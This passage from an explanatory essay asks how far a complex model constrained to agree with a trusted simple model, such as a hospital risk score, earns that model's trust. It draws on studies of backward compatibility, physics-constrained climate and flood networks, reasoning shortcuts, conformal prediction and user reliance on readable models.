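| Equally trustworthy copy | 60 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 45 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 50 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 8 |

The last two copies overestimate serious disease, which may be acceptable if doctors use the software to decide whom to test further.

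Applied to the constraints described in earlier sections, the definitions give these results:

| Method | What it guarantees | Kind of copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | The trusted model's answer on every covered case | Justifiably trustworthy on those cases |
| Subsumption constraint, yes-or-no answers | The right answer on training cases that the trusted model got right | Justifiably trustworthy on those cases |
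| Band that can only raise the predicted risk | A risk no lower than the trusted model's | Weakly trustworthy for "dies", if no risk is exactly 0% or 100% |
| Band in both directions | A risk within $\varepsilon$ of the trusted model's | None |
| Rule that a risk factor never lowers the risk | The direction of one effect | None |
| Distillation | Nothing exact | None |

The definitions are too strict for the two-sided band. If death is the relevant outcome, a copy that gives a risk of 9.9% instead of 10% fails all of them, though few hospitals would care about the difference. The definitions are also too lenient, because they require only that the copy match the original, not what happened to the patient. Under these definitions, a perfect copy of a model with the asthma fault is justifiably trustworthy, but a complex model that corrects one of the trusted model's mistakes is not a justifiably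 trustworthy copy on that case.

A constrained model therefore inherits trust only within fairly narrow limits. Where the constraint guarantees that both models give the same answers, evidence for the trusted model's answers is also evidence for the complex model's. Evidence about other cases or outcomes does not carry over. Faults carry over more easily. Ceragioli and Primiero cite an earlier result that inexact copies preserve the original's violations of safety properties but need not preserve its compliance with them.

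Repeated copying widens the gap between a model and the original. Suppose the original puts the risk of serious hepatitis at 30%, and each new version halves the remaining probability that the patient is fine. The risk rises to 65%, then 82.5%, then about 91%. Every version is a weakly trustworthy copy of the one before and of the original, yet the software ends up flagging nearly everyone. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two series of such copies can start from identical systems and never agree again. A hospital that updates its model every year should therefore compare each version with the original trusted model and patient outcomes, as well as last year's version.

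### New errors that an average conceals

Inside the region, the complex model can do as well as the simple one on average and still do much worse on one kind of case. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) simulated an update to software that reads printed and handwritten characters. They trained the new version on five times as much data, but deliberately confused the digit 0 with the letter o, and i with l, in a quarter of the relevant labels. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and the new version kept 89% of the old version's right answers. But its accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0, and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, whose labels the researchers had not changed.

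A company might have used the old version to spot fraudulent receipts from "Zup", an imitation of 7up. The researchers estimated that the update raised the chance of misreading at least one letter of that name from 49% to 84.6%. A limit on the average rate of negative flips could easily allow this, since 0 and Z are only two of 62 characters. Srivastava and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the old model's successes, using photographs with some of the car and truck labels swapped. This improved overall accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the overall level.

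They also show that we can learn little about the next version of a model from testing the current one. They trained pairs of logistic regressions on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. On average, the second model in each pair was right on 94.5% of the cases the first got right, so it made new errors on about 4% of all test cases. The cases with new errors differed from pair to pair, and over many pairs they included about 800 of the 1,973 test cases, or 40.5%.

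### Known laws in unfamiliar conditions

The best evidence on whether constrained models perform well under new conditions comes from studies of weather, climate and rivers, where researchers can impose laws of physics on a model and then test it on conditions absent from the training data.

*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) trained neural networks on 42 million samples to replace the part of a climate model that simulates clouds and rising air. One network had conservation laws built into its structure, so it conserved mass, energy and radiation to within the computer's rounding error. It was about as accurate as an unconstrained network in the climate it had trained on. Both networks failed when the simulated sea surface was warmed by 4°C, with errors such as a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens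 the air.

The constraint may still have helped a little. *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019), by the same four researchers, reported that constrained networks performed better under a 4°C warming than an unconstrained one. But the unconstrained network failed badly, so outperforming it does not show that the constrained networks were accurate.

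Rescaling the data helped more. Warm air can hold far more water vapour, so the amount of vapour in a warmer climate exceeds anything in the training data. Relative humidity changes much less. When Beucler and colleagues gave the network relative humidity instead, its predictions for the warmer climate improved significantly, and rescaling the outputs helped too. Rescaling directly supports the premise about new cases by making them resemble the old ones.

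Weather forecasts in Switzerland gave a similar result. In *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity*, Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues (2022) corrected forecasts at 131 weather stations using neural networks that had to obey the physical relationships between temperature, pressure and humidity. The constraints removed every violation of those relationships, and the average temperature error was 1.34°C with them and 1.36°C without. The researchers also trained the networks without any summer data and tested them on summer. Errors grew as the days got hotter, by about as much with the constraints as without. The constraints seemed to help slightly when training data were scarce. Zanetta and colleagues conclude that constraints can help a model fill gaps between known cases, but do not fix a neural network's weakness on cases outside that range.

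In one study, a neural network that had to account for all the water entering and leaving a river basin predicted large floods less well than the same kind of network without that requirement. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) predicted river flow in 498 American basins. It trained the networks only on years whose largest flood was of a size expected at least once every five years, then tested them on years with bigger floods. The constraint may have hurt because rainfall records contain errors, which a network can correct more easily if it doesn't have to balance the recorded water. *MC-LSTM* (2021), which introduced the constrained network, had found it significantly better than the ordinary one on the highest 2% of flows, but its test did not keep large floods out of the training data.

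*Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) used neural networks to add detail to coarse climate maps, constraining them to conserve quantities such as mass. The constraints improved the results, and improved them more on data unlike the training data.

These experiments suggest that a model with a hard constraint still satisfies it when conditions change, but often stops being accurate. That is roughly what one would expect, because conserving energy rules out some errors, but many wrong forecasts conserve energy too. A constraint that specifies the answer in the new range can reduce errors much more if it is right, as the penalty on the strength of old concrete did. None of these experiments took its constraint from a trusted predictive model, so they are only indirect evidence about a hospital that does.

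### Obeying the rule for the wrong reason

A model can also satisfy a rule on every tested case by assigning the wrong meanings to the rule's terms. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this failure a *reasoning shortcut*. The paper studies systems in which a neural network first picks out facts from an image and fixed logical rules then turn those facts into a decision.

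Their example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will stop correctly every time, even on a training set that contains every possible scene. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

A network can easily give the right answers while misreading the facts they depend on. Suppose it has to identify three yes-or-no facts, and the rule is that the answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are true. There are eight combinations of facts, four for each answer. The network gets every answer right as long as it reads each combination as any of the four with the same answer. That allows $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways of reading the facts, and only one is correct. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 highly accurate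 models on this task with each of three methods, and all 90 had learned an incorrect reading, called a shortcut. When they forced the models to treat each fact separately, none of them learned a shortcut.

Their other experiments used the F1 score, here out of 100. In one, a network had to add two handwritten digits but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training. With one method, it scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. In another, which used real driving scenes, a system with a method that guarantees compliance with safety rules scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the 21 facts behind them. Adding labels for the facts raised the score on facts to 60.5 and lowered the score on actions to 68.2.

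Reasoning shortcuts weaken proofs as well as tests. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of engineers trying to verify that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the network has learned the wrong concept of a pedestrian, the proof doesn't establish that the car will stop for real ones. Developers can sometimes detect this risk in advance. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) does so by checking logically whether the rules allow exactly one reading of the facts or several.

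The problem is probably smaller for patient charts than for images, because a chart records asthma explicitly and the network does not have to detect it.

### Cases that the constraint does not cover

People adopt a complex model because they expect it to outperform the simple one. A subsumption constraint that held perfectly, even on new cases, would rule out negative flips. All of the gain in accuracy would then come from positive flips, which occur where the trusted model is wrong and the constraint requires nothing.

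Most of the trusted model's errors usually lie outside the region of reliability. Suppose the region contains 60% of patients, and the trusted model is right about 95% of them and 70% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 85%. A flawless complex model could add 3 percentage points to that inside the region and 12 outside it, so four fifths of the possible benefit is where the trusted model's record gives no support.

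The flood study shows that a complex model can deserve more confidence than an established one on cases beyond the training range. In a direct comparison on these bigger floods, both of Frame and colleagues' networks predicted better than a traditional hydrological model fitted to the same years and the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes. The network without the constraint was the most accurate.

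A hospital can make the same comparison if it has labelled patients from outside the region. If the observed accuracy is 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 400 such patients and about 12 with 40. With only 40, the hospital could fail to notice that the model is worse than the rule it replaces.

When the choice of treatment affects the outcome, the hospital needs a prospective trial. Suppose 11% of the patients outside the region die under usual care, and the hospital hopes the complex model will reduce this to 9%. A trial needs about 3,500 such patients in each group, by the standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Enrolling patients from inside the region would not help detect it.

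A simpler safeguard is to have the complex model refer uncertain cases to a doctor. This works only as well as the model estimates its own uncertainty. Srivastava and colleagues found that most of the new errors in their credit models occurred where the models were unsure, but some occurred where one of the models was confident.

*Conformal prediction* gives a more dependable estimate. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, describe a doctor who receives a set of possible diagnoses, such as "B or D", with a guarantee that such sets contain the right diagnosis at least 95% of the time. The usual version works as follows:

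1. Developers set aside labelled cases that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. They score how typical each case's true outcome is, according to the model.
3. They find the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.
4. For a new patient, they score every possible diagnosis and keep those that score at least this much.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance of happening. The guarantee holds for any model, including a black box, though a poor model produces large sets. When the outcome is yes or no, a set that contains both answers amounts to declining to predict.

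The 95% is an average over all patients. Sets that are right for 99% of patients inside the region and 89% outside it would still meet the guarantee if 60% of patients were inside. A hospital can avoid this by using only patients from outside the region in the first step and applying the resulting cut-off only to such patients. This still assumes that new patients come from the same source. Bellotti and Zhao warn that a model may be used on people unlike those in its data, or that the population may change over time.

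Systems with reasoning shortcuts need to express uncertainty about the facts as well as the decision. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes a method that lowers a system's confidence in facts that a shortcut may have affected, so users can spot weak predictions.

### Trusting a model because it is readable

Even if every premise is true, people may rely on the model in the wrong cases. One hope is that users will notice when a simple, readable model makes a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

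Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the predictions were almost always identical, so differences in behaviour came from how the model looked.

People who saw the model as a formula using two facts were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box using eight facts. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they did not act on that confidence.

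The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed what caused it.

In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment among people who received no warning. People who were warned about the unusual combination of rooms corrected the model more, and readability made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because the formula gave them too much to look at.

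The participants were members of the public, and the model was a single linear formula, so doctors using a familiar points score might behave differently. But the result is evidence against assuming that people will catch a model's errors because they can read it. The law students in the bail study, by contrast, trusted a model because of a description that left out its worst features.

### A familiar rule inside a black box

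None of these experiments tested a black box containing a rule its users already know, so we can only infer whether such a rule would make people careless.

The apartment experiments give only weak grounds for expecting a constrained model to inherit the trust placed in the simple one. If people missed the readable model's errors because they saw too much detail, a rule hidden inside a black box should not have that effect, because it adds nothing to the screen. People also did not follow the readable model more closely on ordinary cases, which they might have done if readability had simply made them trust it more.

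Experience with the model seems a more likely cause. A doctor who tries it on familiar patients will mostly choose patients from inside the region, where the constraint makes the model agree with the rule. Twenty good answers for those patients are little evidence of how the model does on others, but the doctor may come to trust it for everyone. Saying that a model "respects the established guideline" could encourage the same mistake, because the statement is true but doesn't mention where the guideline applies.

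A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers would give all participants the same predictions, tell a random half that the model never contradicts a rule they know, and count how often each group corrects serious errors outside the region the rule covers. They could also test whether it helps to show a message in each of those cases that the trusted rule does not cover this patient, modelled on the warning about unusual apartments.
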